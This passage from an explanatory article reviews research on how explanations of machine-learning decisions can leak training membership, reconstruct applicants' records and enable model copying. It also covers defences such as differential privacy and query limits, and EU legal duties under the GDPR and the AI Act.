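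How much a flag reveals depends on how many of the candidates were in the training data. The table applies the best result to 10,000 candidates.

| Candidates in the training data | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Chance that a flagged record was in the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 (one in two) | 257 | 50 | 84% |
| 100 (one in a hundred) | 5 | 99 | 5% |

An attacker who already suspects that someone was in the training data could come close to confirming it, but one searching a large population would mostly identify people who were not in the data. In both cases, the attack misses about 95% of the training records.

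Stronger attacks exist, but how much explanations contribute to them is less clear. Oksuz and colleagues describe an attack by Liu and colleagues that alters the parts of an image the explanation ranks as most or least important and tracks how the model's confidence falls. It identified 2.2% to 3.7% of training images while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of other images. At the 3.7% rate, a flagged image would have about a 27% chance of being a training image even if only 1% of the candidates were. However, a version that altered the images without using any explanation also did much better than older attacks, so part of the gain came from the method of querying. In a more direct comparison by Ezzeddine and colleagues, using recordings of brain activity, adding counterfactuals raised an attack's accuracy from 58% to 77%.

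*DeepLeak* (Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 explanation methods on image classifiers and reported up to 74.9% more leakage than earlier work had found. The attacker sees only explanations, so predictions cannot help the attack. But the main version favours the attacker because the attack is developed on a model trained with some of the target model's own training images. Its examples of other images come from a different source, so the attack may partly learn to tell the two kinds of image apart. In a standard set-up, with both kinds of example from the same source, the attack found between 0.07% and 0.52% of training images at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Several of those results are about what chance would produce.

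### Reconstructing the explained record

An attacker may also want to know what is in the record an explanation describes. Luo, Jiang and Xiao (2022), in *Feature Inference Attack on Shapley Values*, studied reports that list each feature's contribution to a decision but leave out the feature's value. A demonstration on Google's AI Platform showed only the contributions, while those for IBM's toolkit and the SHAP software also showed the values. A customer might post a contributions-only report online, or a company might send it unencrypted to a contractor, because neither thinks of it as containing the customer's data.

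For a linear model, it does contain them. The contribution of feature *i* is

*s*ᵢ = *w*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ − *r*ᵢ),

where *x*ᵢ is the person's value and *r*ᵢ is a reference value, such as an average. Suppose the reference income is €40,000 and each extra €1,000 adds 0.02 to the score. If a report gives income a contribution of −0.30, the applicant earns €15,000 less than the reference, or €25,000.

For more complex models, the attacker can learn the relationship between explanation reports and records from examples. Luo and colleagues tested this attack on explanation tools from Google, Microsoft and IBM. The attacker submitted their own records, trained a small neural network to reconstruct those records from the reports, and then applied the network to other people's reports. After 100 queries, the reconstructed values were off by an average of about 10% of each feature's range. A second attacker,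 who had no realistic records and submitted random ones, could still recover at least 30% of the features, with an average error of about 14%.

The reconstructed records belonged to people who were not in the training data, so the leak does not depend on the model having memorised anyone. The leak was worst for the features that mattered most to the model. In credit card data, the reconstruction error was 6% of the range for the most influential of the features examined and as high as 28% for features with little influence. This leak is hard to avoid because an explanation is supposed to be informative about the influential features.

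It is less clear how much the explanations leak beyond what the prediction already reveals, because Luo and colleagues compared their attack with random guessing and not with an attack that uses the prediction. In one test on the Adult data, the attack's average error was 7.7%, compared with 19.3% for values drawn at random from the real distribution. Always guessing each feature's median would have been a harder baseline, since on average it can't do worse than a random draw. The same attack on LIME explanations had an error of 18.8%, barely better than random guessing, although an attack designed for LIME might do better.

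Oksuz and colleagues report that Duddu and Boutet inferred attributes such as race and sex more accurately from explanations than from predictions. The inference worked even when the model had never received the attribute, because other features were correlated with it.

### What the defences protect

Differential privacy gives the firmest protection for training records. It limits mathematically how much any one record can change what a computation releases, and the strength of the limit depends on a number called ε. Pawelczyk and colleagues prove that if the counterfactuals meet this standard, no attacker's balanced accuracy at identifying training records can exceed

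½ + (1 − e^(−ε)) / 2.

With ε at 0.1, an attacker's accuracy is limited to about 55%, close to guessing, but with ε at 1 the limit is 82%. If a company trains the model itself with differential privacy, explanations computed only from that model have the same protection. This usually makes the model less accurate, and it may also mean that rejected applicants have to change more to be approved.

This protection doesn't extend to the other two targets. A competitor can still copy a model trained with differential privacy. The person who asks for an explanation is usually not in the training data, so the guarantee doesn't cover their record. A company could in principle apply differential privacy to the explained record too, but Luo and colleagues point out that everyone would then receive nearly the same explanation.

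A company can also alter explanations before releasing them. Ben Hmida and colleagues capped extreme scores, set weak ones to zero and added random noise, or adjusted the explanation method's settings. This cut membership leakage by between 46.5% and 95%, with an average utility loss of at most 3.3%. They measured utility by how stable an explanation stays when the input changes slightly. An explanation that was identical for everyone would be perfectly stable but useless, so the small loss is weak evidence that people could still use the explanations. They also chose the settings that worked best against their own attack, so the protection isn't guaranteed against a different one.

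Alterations that hide membership may do nothing against other attacks. Oksuz and colleagues cite a test in which perturbing the explanations changed the accuracy of copied models by at most 0.65 percentage points. When Luo and colleagues rounded each feature's contribution to one of as few as five values, their main attack worked almost as well as before. Generating counterfactuals with differential privacy looks more promising against copying. Oksuz and colleagues report that it lowered the copies' fidelity towards what an attacker could achieve without counterfactuals.

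Limiting or monitoring queries works only against attacks that need many of them. Aïvodji and colleagues reached about 90% fidelity with 250 queries, which an attacker could send in one batch or spread across several accounts. The attack that reconstructs records from features' contributions needs about 100 queries, and the membership attack based on counterfactual distance needs one per person. Neither limiting nor monitoring queries helps once a report has been stolen or shared. For that case, Oksuz and colleagues recommend storing explanations as carefully as the personal data behind them, with encryption, restricted access and deletion after a set time.

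### The legal duty to explain

The simplest defence would be to stop giving explanations, but it would be incomplete because attackers can sometimes build their own from a model's predictions. Withholding explanations may also be illegal in the European Union.

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions about them. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on what this means, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used, and that a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested that a company might meet the duty by telling people how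 far different personal data would have led to a different result. Such information is close to a counterfactual explanation, which Aïvodji and colleagues used to copy models.

The Court also held that a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court. That body then weighs the company's interests against the individual's to decide how much the individual receives. National law can't replace this weighing with a general exemption for trade secrets.

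Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions with legal or similarly serious effects that rely on certain high-risk systems. It was originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU has since postponed the main rules for high-risk systems, so it is unclear when people can rely on this right in practice.

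Neither law requires a company to explain hypothetical decisions to anyone who asks. A lender could check each applicant's identity and give only one explanation per real application. This would make it much harder to collect the hundreds of counterfactuals needed to copy a complex model. It would protect a simple linear model less, because a few exact explanations can reveal the model, and it would not protect applicants if someone else obtained their reports.
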